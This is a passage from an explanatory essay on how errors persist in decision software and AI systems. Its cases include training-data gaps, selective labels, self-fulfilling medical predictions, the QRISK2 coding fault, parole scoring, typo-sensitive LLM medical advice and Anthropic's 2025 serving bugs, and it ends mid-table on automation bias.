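If a case type occurs once in 500 cases, a randomly drawn training set of 1,000 cases has about a 13.5 percent chance of containing no examples of it. The developers would need about 1,500 cases to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

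A single example is rarely enough for a model to learn from. If a type of case makes up one in 500 records, a training set of 1,000 will contain two examples on average, and there is a 95 percent chance that it has fewer than five. The developers would need 50,000 records to expect a hundred examples.

A hospital also has many rare types of patient. If fifty types each account for one in 500 cases, a training set of 1,000 cases will miss about seven of them on average. The set is unlikely to miss any particular type, but it will almost certainly miss some.

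Programs that give ethical advice have far fewer training cases. METHAD, for example, was built from 69. If a dilemma makes up 1 percent of a hospital's ethics consultations, a random sample of 69 cases has an even chance of missing it. METHAD's cases were not random, since they came from published collections, whose editors presumably prefer instructive dilemmas to common ones.

How developers collect records can matter more than how many they collect. Even ten million records from the invented hospital would have included no dialysis patients as long as another clinic was treating them.

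### How averages hide the errors

Say a neglected type makes up 1 percent of cases, and the system is wrong about 60 percent of them but only 5 percent of the rest. Its total error rate is

0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0555

or 5.55 percent instead of 5. In a test on 1,000 cases, chance alone typically moves the error rate by about 0.7 percentage points, so nobody would notice the difference.

The same test would contain about ten cases of the neglected type, and the system would get about six of them wrong. If its true error rate on such cases were 5 percent, six or more errors in ten would happen in about three of every million tests. The test results therefore contain strong evidence of the fault, but people will find it only if they think to look at those ten cases separately and the records have a field that identifies them.

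Checking every possible group produces false alarms. If a system had a uniform 5 percent error rate, about a dozen of 1,000 groups of ten cases each would have three or more errors by chance. A group with a 60 percent error rate would stand out from these, but one with a 30 percent error rate often would not.

Averages can also make two very different problem-solvers look alike. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave word puzzles to 100 people and nine language models. The people got 65.8 percent right and the models 67.9 percent. But half the puzzles were well-known riddles and half were altered versions. The people did much better on the altered ones, while the models did much worse.

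### Confident answers to unfamiliar cases

A fitted rule is a formula that turns any set of inputs into an output. Unless developers add a way for the software to abstain, it will produce a score for a patient unlike anyone in its data. Imagine that the invented hospital estimates the risk of return from a, the number of admissions in the past year:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 0.3a))

No patient in the training data had more than five admissions. The formula gives a score of 12 percent for a patient with no admissions and 38 percent for one with five. For a woman who was admitted 20 times for a course of chemotherapy, which she has finished, it gives 98 percent. The hospital has no data on patients like her to support a score so close to certainty.

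Other rules make unfamiliar patients look ordinary. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions and gives each one the average risk of the training patients in the same group. If none of the questions is about dialysis, a dialysis patient gets the same score as an otherwise similar patient with working kidneys. The nurse sees only a percentage and can't tell from it whether it is based on five hundred similar patients or none.

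Language models have a related weakness. They learn to predict text, so when a question resembles a much-discussed one, they may give the familiar answer even if an important fact has changed. Shelly Soffer and three colleagues tested this with puzzles and medical ethics cases, and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of them work, describes two of the cases in *Like Humans, AI Can Jump to Conclusions*.

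In an old puzzle, a boy is hurt in a car accident with his father. The surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son, and many people fail to realise that the surgeon is his mother. Researchers rewrote the puzzle to say that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. In the usual version of another case, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. When the researchers changed the case so that the parents had agreed, many models still recommended overriding a refusal that the parents had not made.

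A doctor would spot that mistake immediately, since there is no refusal to override. Such a mistake would be harder to spot when the familiar answer still sounds reasonable. The 17-year-old in Byrnes and Robinson's HIV case resembles the textbook minor who refuses life-saving treatment, and "treat him anyway" is a respectable answer to that textbook case. Staff might not realise that this answer ignores how often they would have to use force.

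Mount Sinai's announcement says only that "some" or "many" models made these errors, but two studies from 2026 give figures for newer models. Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the dates need no explanation. Each model answered every puzzle ten times.

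| Who answered | Correct on original riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 91 percent of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't. The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse on the altered version. This is good evidence that the models were partly recalling answers.

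The test is limited because the researchers ran the models without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and because some of the altered riddles are odd. One is "What has keys and can open locks?", for which both a locksmith and a keychain count as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result also suggests that the weakness is not inherent in language models.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, ran a similar test on diagnosis, and some of their models do reason before answering. They wrote 5,383 pairs of nearly identical cases covering 49 diseases. The decisive findings differ within each pair, so the correct diagnosis does too. GPT-5 got 54.3 percent of the original cases right. Given the altered versions of those cases, it repeated the original diagnosis 51.9 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 60.9 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet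 4.5 43 percent.

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary practice, because the researchers picked cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely. However, four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96 percent valid.

GPT-5's reasoning ignored the decisive finding in more than a third of its errors. Chen and colleagues also built a procedure that makes a model list the patient's findings and then check what evidence is missing for each possible disease. Combined with a store of worked cases, the procedure reduced how often one model repeated the old diagnosis for altered cases from 43.5 to 33.8 percent.

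### Outcomes that nobody records

In the invented hospital, these gaps can close once the missing cases start to arrive. After a year, the new ward might have records showing whether 50 dialysis patients returned, and developers can add these to the training data and refit the rule.

The rule also needs an input that sets these patients apart. Suppose it has none, and the 50 patients look the same on paper as 950 others whose risk really is 12 percent. Refitting gives all 1,000 the same average:

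(950 × 0.12 + 50 × 0.35) / 1,000 = 0.13

The dialysis patients' score goes up from 12 to 13 percent, and they still get no visit.

This hospital finds out what happened to most of the patients it did not visit, but a bank that turns down a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call outcomes "selective labels" when they are available only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans, school and job admissions, healthcare and criminal justice as examples.

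Doctors give the definitive test for a disease mostly to patients they already suspect of having it. If software gives a low score to a woman with unusual symptoms, she may go home untested, and researchers who study only tested patients will not count her as a missed case. Medical researchers have known a version of this problem as "verification bias" since at least 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns the diagnosis of heart attacks and related conditions, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017.

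Bail is a common example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the outcomes risk software predicts are missing for everyone the judge detained, because a defendant who stays in jail until trial cannot skip the trial or commit a crime in town. The released defendants may also be a poor guide to the detained ones, because the judge may know things that are not in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem.

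Suppose a judge talks to 100 defendants with identical records and releases 60 who have a steady home. Of those 60, 10 percent reoffend. Of the 40 she detains, 40 percent would have reoffended if released. The true rate for all 100 is 22 percent, but software fitted to the released defendants will estimate 10 percent, and a test on released defendants will confirm that figure.

The problem can become permanent when the software itself decides which cases go through. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses this for AI systems that choose which actions to try, and its formula applies equally to people who apply for loans:

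share of new training data ∝ share of applicants × chance of acceptance

If applicants of a certain type have no chance of acceptance, that type stays absent from the new data no matter how many apply. Their low score prevents the bank from collecting the outcomes that could correct it.

A gap in the training data tends to last longer if it causes errors that exclude people than if it causes errors that let them in. A bank notices when its lending software approves too many market gardeners, because some of them default, but if the software rejects too many, the bank loses good customers without ever knowing it.

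### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Sometimes an institution does record the outcome, but its own decision caused that outcome. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma. If doctors withdraw life support because they predict that a patient will do badly, and the patient dies, the records show a correct prediction even if the patient would otherwise have woken up.

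*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that people believe, act on and thereby bring about. This includes cases where the patient would have died anyway. The prediction did no harm in those cases, but nobody can tell from the death that the prediction was right.

Software can harm a whole group of patients and look better as a result. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it starts treating only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is now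 withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit more.

The model's ranking score is the chance that it rates a random survivor above a random non-survivor. In an invented example to illustrate what happens to this score, there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| Policy | Slow tumours: alive after 6 months | Fast tumours: alive after 6 months | Ranking score |
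|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Treat only slow tumours | 60 | 20 | 71% |

When twenty more patients die within six months, the model's ranking score rises by eleven points. The gap between the two groups has widened in the direction the model predicted, so survivors are easier to tell from non-survivors.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting like this, with two groups of patients and a hospital that used to treat either everybody or nobody. They prove that the ranking score cannot fall when a treatment helps everyone but the hospital starts giving it only to patients with good predicted outcomes. In their simulations, the problem occurred without unusually strong treatment effects. They used no data from real hospitals, so their work shows that such harm is possible but not how common it is.

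A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either the hospital has not changed anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. We should therefore expect a useful model to lose some calibration.

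But the check does not show why survival fell. A statistician might conclude that the model overestimated survival and refit it to predict 20 percent. The prediction would then be accurate for untreated patients, and the decision not to treat them would seem better justified.

Successful treatment can make a good model look inaccurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of software that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs that prevent the drop, so the software appears to have overestimated the risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports a simulation in which a model scored worse the more often doctors treated the patients it flagged and the better the treatment worked, although the model itself was unchanged. A hospital that relied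 on the lower scores might replace a model that was saving lives.

### Three rounds of retraining

Retraining can repeat this error in every new version. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital with a few ECMO machines, which add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Because the treatment is expensive and risky, the hospital offers it only to patients for whom a model predicts at least a 10 percent chance of survival. The model predicts a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Such patients get no ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts a survival rate of zero for them.

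A more detailed numerical example shows how a shortage of training cases can start the process. Assume that 25 percent of these patients survive with ECMO and 5 percent without it. The original records contain only eleven such patients, all treated with ECMO, and one survived. At a true survival rate of 25 percent, one or no survivors among eleven patients would occur by chance about 20 percent of the time. Forty new patients then arrive in each round, after which the hospital adds their outcomes to the data and refits the model.

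| Round | Data behind the prediction | Predicted survival | Offered ECMO? | Survivors among 40 | Survivors if all had ECMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 survivor in 11 | 9.1% | No | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 survivors in 51 | 5.9% | No | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 survivors in 91 | 5.5% | No | 2 | 10 |

After three rounds, 24 people have died who would have survived with ECMO, yet the prediction seems increasingly reliable. With one survivor in eleven, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 38 percent, which includes the true figure of 25 percent. With five in 91, it narrows to between 2 and 12 percent and excludes the true figure. The new data mostly measure how many patients survive without ECMO, but the hospital uses the result to decide who would benefit from it.

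A doctor who compared the predictions with her own patients' outcomes would find them about right. If better machines raised survival with ECMO to 40 percent, the hospital's data would look the same. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such improvements would go unnoticed.

A model built from scratch can still be affected by the one it replaces. Scotland's health service has a tool called SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* acknowledges that when researchers developed the fourth version, family doctors could already see scores from the third and might have acted on them. For example, a man's risk of admission might drop from 40 percent to 15 percent because his doctor sees a high score and adjusts his medicines. A model fitted to records like his may treat similar patients as low-risk.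 If doctors then stop paying them extra attention, their risk goes back up to 40 percent.

An ethics program could influence its successor even more directly. If a hospital replaced its ethicist with a program like METHAD and later trained a new program on the hospital's past decisions, many of the "correct" answers in the training data would be the old program's recommendations. The new program could match those answers perfectly and, in doing so, repeat all the old program's mistakes.

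### When new data correct a gap

The ECMO hospital could break the cycle by treating some of these patients despite their low scores. If it picked one in five at random, it would treat eight in the first round, and two would survive on average. If the developers then counted only treated patients, the prediction would rise to 3 in 19, or 16 percent, and the whole group would qualify for ECMO in the next round.

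If they instead pool treated and untreated patients, and two of the 32 who had no ECMO survived, the prediction is 5 in 51, or 9.8 percent. The group still falls below the threshold, so the hospital has to record who received ECMO and use that information when it retrains the model. Even then, there is a 10 percent chance that none of the eight survive, and the error would then last at least another round.

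The lottery must include patients below the cutoff. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* notes that randomizing only among options above a threshold leaves the rest with no chance, and proposes a guaranteed minimum chance for every option.

A lottery for a few places on scarce machines may be defensible, but few people would want a court to jail defendants at random. However, judges already differ in strictness. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have detained, and their outcomes fill in part of the missing data. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) mentions this use of differences between decision-makers. One drawback of using software to make decisions uniform is that it would remove this comparison.

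Van Amsterdam's and Balcarcel's teams both recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some hospitals or care teams get the software and others do not. Such a trial compares what happens to patients, so it could reveal that more transplant patients die where doctors use the model. Balcarcel's team warns that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

Cases where staff override a recommendation also provide useful data. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, and giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. But doctors do not choose these patients at random. If they override the software only for the fittest transplant patients, 40 percent of those patients might survive, and a model fitted to them would overestimate the other patients' chances.

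*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives two conditions under which it is enough to observe outcomes for only some cases. First, among cases with the same recorded features, the decision must not depend on anything unrecorded that also affects the outcome. Second, every type of case must have some chance of being selected. Doctors' overrides often violate the first condition, and a strict cutoff violates the second.

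When an outcome can never be known, experts can estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* uses specialists' judgments of whether patients with brain injuries would have recovered if treatment had continued. These judgments are better than assuming that everyone who died would have died anyway. But the specialists trained in hospitals that withdrew treatment from such patients, so they may share the pessimism that led to the withdrawals.

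Binding authority makes most of these repairs harder. If staff must follow every recommendation, there are no overrides to learn from, and the only patients treated against the software's advice are those in a planned experiment. This gives Byrnes and Robinson an argument that does not depend on what the staff think. Doctors who always carry out the software's refusals to treat will produce no evidence against those refusals, even if they doubt every recommendation.

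## Coding errors and mistyped data

A coding error can last as long as a gap in the training data, even though a programmer may be able to fix the error by changing one line, while a gap can take years of new records to fill. The harm an error does depends mostly on where it occurs.

When the clerk at the invented hospital typed 38 instead of 83, she lowered one woman's score. Suppose the rule gives extra points to patients aged 65 or over, and a programmer types 85 by mistake. If 3,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients a year are between 65 and 84, this error lowers 3,000 scores every year.

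| Where the wrong value sits | Whom it affects |
|---|---|
| A form used for one decision | One person, once |
| A person's stored record | One person, each time somebody uses the record |
| A default for blank fields | Everyone with a blank in that field |
| A table that translates codes | Everyone with the wrongly translated code |
| A constant in the formula | Everyone to whom that part of the formula applies |

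OXREC's wrong constant affected every drug user. A coding error likewise recurs whenever its condition is met, whether that condition is as broad as "has never been in prison" or as narrow as "uses a certain nasal spray".

### The heart-risk calculator in SystmOne

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. British family doctors use it to decide whom to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The model itself was sound and, unlike NICE Framingham, did not overestimate risk when the two were compared. But many doctors used a version that the software company TPP had built into SystmOne, its patient-record system, which about 2,600 practices had.

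Medical records store diagnoses as codes. QRISK2 used a set of codes called Read 2, while SystmOne used another called CTV3, so the software needed a table to translate between them. TPP said that some codes were already missing from the tool before the company integrated it, and that mistakes in the translation made the problem worse, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). If the table lacked a code for an irregular heartbeat, for example, which raises the risk of a stroke, the calculator would treat every patient with that code as having a normal heartbeat, and their scores would be too low.

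The formula worked correctly on the data it received. Pulse's *In full*, which reprints a letter from NHS England to family doctors, reports that scores could be wrong when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record. The mapping errors had no effect if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the details by hand, and they did not affect the online version of QRISK2. Automatic filling saves doctors work and prevents occasional typing mistakes, but here it introduced the same error in every practice that used it.

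Any doctor could have exposed the fault by scoring a few patients twice, once with automatic filling and once by typing in the data. But automatic filling is meant to save typing, so few doctors would have had a reason to try. Patients would not have noticed either, because someone told that their risk is 8 percent cannot tell that it should be 11.

### Seven years to find, six weeks to fix

Some of the errors dated from 2009. TPP identified them in April 2016, but the official accounts do not explain what led the company to look. It may have suspected a problem earlier, because Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports doctors' leaders as saying that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracies for some months.

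The medicines regulator, the MHRA, heard about the problem on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016). The regulator also ordered TPP to switch the calculator off. By 9 June, the MHRA (2016) had announced that the problem was fixed, about six weeks after it learned of a fault that had lasted roughly seven years.

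Mullainathan's claim that software is easy to fix holds up well here, at least for the code, but dealing with the effects on patients took longer. Seven years of wrong scores were still in their records, and some patients had moved to practices that used other systems, so the national health data agency had to trace them and warn their new doctors. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) describes a programme that year to review the affected patients. TPP funded it, and practices received £6.50 per patient. Practices had until 31 October, more than sixteen months after the repair, to start any treatment that a patient turned out to need.

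By then, the coding error had put a wrong value in each of thousands of patients' records. Correcting the translation table prevented further errors but did not fix those records.

TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 per practice. The true number of people with a wrong score is uncertain. The lists sent to doctors were mainly of patients whose old and new scores fell on different sides of a treatment threshold, so a patient whose score should have been 25 percent instead of 22 might not appear on them. The new scores also used current data, so a man who went from 9 percent in 2010 to 13 percent in 2016 might simply have grown older.

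The regulator called the overall risk to patients low, and tests suggested that old and new scores differed little on average. Since 2014, national guidance has recommended offering statins to patients with a risk above 10 percent, down from 20 percent, if lifestyle changes do not help or are unsuitable. Close to the threshold, even a small error could mean that a patient was not offered a statin.

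Doctors could not always work out what the right score would have been. Some patients were taking statins because their old score was above 10 percent, and their new score was below that. But statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so the new score did not show whether the patient had ever needed the drug. NHS England advised doctors to explain this uncertainty and let patients choose between continuing statins and trying a period without them.

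TPP described the calculator as an advisory tool, while William Beeby, a representative of family doctors, told Pulse that it was "the tool we've been told to use". Both descriptions are fair. Doctors could depart from a score, but the 2014 guidance told them to use only QRISK2 for patients up to the age of 84, as Pulse reported. The errors had already lasted five years by then, so they did not take hold because of that guidance.

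### Pension forecasts that were too high

For years, the British government's online pension tool overestimated how much state pension many users could expect. O'Donnell (2026) describes the fault in a GB News article, *State pension error fixed as HMRC says 'sorry' to 800,000 Britons*.

Millions of employees once "contracted out" of part of the state pension and paid into a workplace or private pension instead. This reduced their state pension, but the forecasting tool left out the deduction and told some of them that they had already earned the full amount. Up to 800,000 people due to reach pension age after April 2029 may have seen such a forecast. HMRC, the tax authority, apologised and corrected the tool on 12 February 2026.

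The article puts the duration at nine years. That matches the time since ministers first heard of the problem in 2017, but the tool opened in February 2016, so the fault may have lasted ten. About 360,000 people had received wrong estimates by 2019. *State pension error hits almost 400,000 workers* (2019), published that June by the consumer organisation Which?, apparently describes the same fault. The government took its first corrective measures about four years after ministers were warned. It therefore tolerated the error for most of the time it lasted, while the people who relied on the forecasts didn't know about it.

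They could not have learned of it from experience either. Those whose forecasts were still wrong in 2026 were at least three years from pension age, so none had yet received a payment lower than forecast.

The mistake could be expensive because people can buy extra years of contributions. A full pension takes 35 years and pays £230.25 a week, so one more year is worth

230.25 / 35 ≈ £6.58 a week

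or about £342 a year. A missing year costs up to £907, which a pensioner would recover in less than three years. Someone who believes they already have the full pension will not buy one.

### One wrong answer at two parole hearings

An input error can also repeat without spreading to anyone else. In 2016 a New York State parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (New York Times, 2017) reports that Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the answers behind his score. COMPAS's maker treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret, so he could not show how much the mistake mattered or persuade anyone to correct it.

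In 2017 he went before the board again with the same faulty score. This time he argued for parole despite it, and he left prison in mid-May. The wrong answer affected only one man, but it counted at two hearings because it stayed in his file.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, use the case to argue that letting people see their own answers is not enough. They also need to see the formula. OXREC's formula is public, so someone with a total of zero who has never been in prison could calculate what a mistaken "yes" for drug misuse does to the two-year risk of any new offence:

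1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × 0.571) = 0.593

The correct figure is 43.9 percent, so the mistake changes the label from "medium" to "high". Rodríguez could identify the wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment but could not recalculate the score.

*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a reply to their article, accepts that transparency is important but objects that algorithms usually inform decisions rather than make them. Rodríguez's second hearing supports that objection, since the board released him with the score unchanged, but he spent the year between the hearings in prison.

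A typo can also make a score too low. Rudin and colleagues describe a Californian defendant with a long criminal record. Somebody entered one item of that record as a much lower figure than the true one, and the resulting score led to his release before trial. He then murdered a bystander. The scoring system was simple and its formula was public, which helps a prisoner contest a score that is too high, but a defendant whose score is too low has no reason to check it.

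### How many forms contain a mistake?

COMPAS draws on up to 137 items of information. Rudin and colleagues suggest that an error rate of only 1 percent could put several wrong entries on almost every person's questionnaire. This overstates the effect. If each item has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99^137 ≈ 0.75

About 40 percent of forms would have two or more mistakes. The broader point still holds, because a form with 13 items, like OXREC's, would contain a mistake only 12 percent of the time. But each item on a short form probably carries more weight, so a single mistake may change the score more.

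The 1 percent is an assumption, and the evidence of such errors in real scores is suggestive at best. In records from Broward County, Florida, Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal histories and the lowest possible score for violence. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon. According to the company, only a person's age and their age at first arrest can lower a score, so the researchers think such results should be impossible unless someone entered the data wrongly or the program left them out. They could not tell which because the formula is secret, and the scores may even have been correct by the company's own rules.

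Typos in old records can also influence a learned rule. Suppose 15 percent of the invented hospital's patients live alone, and that 30 percent of them return within a month, compared with 15 percent of the others. Clerks get this field wrong for one patient in a hundred, at random. Among the patients recorded as living alone, about 5 percent then do not, and the return rate in that group is

0.946 × 30% + 0.054 × 15% ≈ 29.2%

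A rule fitted to these records underestimates the risk for people who live alone by less than a percentage point. Random typos in training data do little harm to any one patient, but the rule applies the resulting small error to everyone who lives alone. Mistakes that are all in the same direction can distort the rule much more.

### Typos that change a chatbot's advice

A misspelled word in a doctor's notes affects an ordinary scoring program only if the program uses the notes. Language models work from the text itself, so spelling can matter. They read words in fragments, and a typo breaks a common word into fragments the model has seldom seen together, as *perturber* (2026) explains. That paper presents a tool for making small changes to text and lists twelve cases in which a plausible edit led a model to a wrong answer.

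Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether such changes affect medical advice. They had a language model make altered copies of patients' messages and case notes that kept all the medical facts. The nine kinds of alteration included typos, extra spaces, hesitant wording, slang and the removal of references to the patient's sex. The study used more than 6,700 clinical scenarios, according to Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*.

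Four models, including GPT-4, then answered three questions about each patient: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should get something like a lab test. The researchers compared the answers with those of clinicians. Recommendations to stay at home rose by 7 to 9 percent for all nine kinds of alteration, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. Slang and dramatic language had the largest effect. The models also made about 7 percent more errors for women, even after the researchers removed every reference to sex.

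The researchers used typos and extra spaces in messages to imitate patients who have limited English or little experience with computers. Such patients are likely to make similar mistakes in every message. If the model gives worse advice whenever a message contains these mistakes, the error repeats across a whole group of people. It is then a fault in the system rather than a one-off error, and correcting one patient's spelling would not remove it.

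Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Sense and Sensitivity* with five other models and ten physicians. They tested changes of tone and of the patient's sex, but not typos. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did (90.5 percent). When the patient wrote more colourfully, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

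Rewriting a message might change which illness it suggests, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Who answered | All three questions | Tests or referral? | Visit? | Stay at home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
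| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −19.5 | −12.5 | −0.7 |

MedGemma, which is built for medical use, was the model least affected by the way patients write, but it was also the least accurate on the original messages. A hospital that chose a model by its accuracy on tidy text would have passed it over.

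The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the first, altered messages made the models more likely to keep patients at home. In the second, most models recommended more care than the physicians thought necessary, and the alterations often increased this tendency. The difference is hard to explain because the studies used different models, messages and alterations. The safer conclusion is that irrelevant features of a message can change a model's advice, and that the direction of the change depends on the model. None of these models is recent as of late 2026, and neither study shows how far newer models share the weakness.

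### A phrase from a bad scan

Errors can also enter a language model through the text it learns from. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that has turned up in about two dozen scientific papers. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and two colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced one source of the phrase to 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software used to digitise the two-column pages had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

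The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" probably also came from a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy," a real technique. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The phrase appeared in the English text of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019.

Snoswell and his colleagues gave language models passages from the old papers to complete. GPT-3 often supplied the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers found that the error persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They think the phrase most likely entered the models through CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for training.

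A misread page would once have confused only the few people who looked at it. Now a model can give the phrase to anyone who asks for help with a microscopy paper, and if the paper is published, the phrase enters the text used to train later models. Correcting the original scan would not undo this, just as correcting the translation table in SystmOne did not remove the old scores. This phrase is at least easy to search for, but a wrong drug dose that spread the same way would look like any other number.

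### Bugs in running a language model

The software that runs a model can also have bugs, even when the model is sound. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported three such bugs, which had made its Claude models give worse answers during August and early September.

The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how the company distributed its traffic then increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. The bug tended to affect the same users repeatedly, because once one of their requests had gone to the wrong kind of server, later ones were likely to go there too.

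The second was a configuration mistake that sometimes gave a high probability to characters that did not belong in the answer, so a few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The third was a flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. When the software picked out the most probable next words, the flaw occasionally made it drop the most probable one.

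Users complained, but Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in opinions about its models. Its own evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different types of hardware.

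In its early weeks, the first bug was also too rare to noticeably change an average score. Errors on a neglected type of case can go unnoticed for the same reason. If eight of 1,000 test questions went to the wrong servers and the model got all eight wrong, its score would fall by less than one percentage point.

These bugs lasted weeks rather than years, probably in part because there were so many users. But signs of the third had appeared in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes went missing and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding the flaw in the compiler, as one of OXREC's bugs had hidden another.

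## Whether the people using a system notice its errors

Users of Claude complained about its bugs while Anthropic's own tests showed nothing wrong. Dutch probation officers worked with swapped formulas for seven years without finding out. The three views of lasting errors disagree first about whether users notice them. Byrnes and Robinson expect staff who must follow a program to stop recognising its bad recommendations. Mullainathan's argument doesn't depend on staff noticing errors, because an outsider with the data can test the software. On the institutional view, staff may notice a good deal, but nobody collects what they know.

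### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias can produce two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice despite information that contradicts it. For example, the invented hospital's software might recommend a home visit for a man whose chart shows that he has moved to a nursing home, and the nurse might drive to his old address. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. The software might recommend nothing for a dialysis patient, and the nurse might not check whether the patient needs help.

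A nurse who accepts wrong advice is not always showing bias, since they might have made the same mistake alone. A good experiment therefore needs to establish what people would have decided without the advice.

### Doctors with a fallible adviser

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians who treat skin conditions 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model assistant built for the study, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

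Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they saw CORA's answers. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they treated advice that conflicted with their own answers depended heavily on the citations.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
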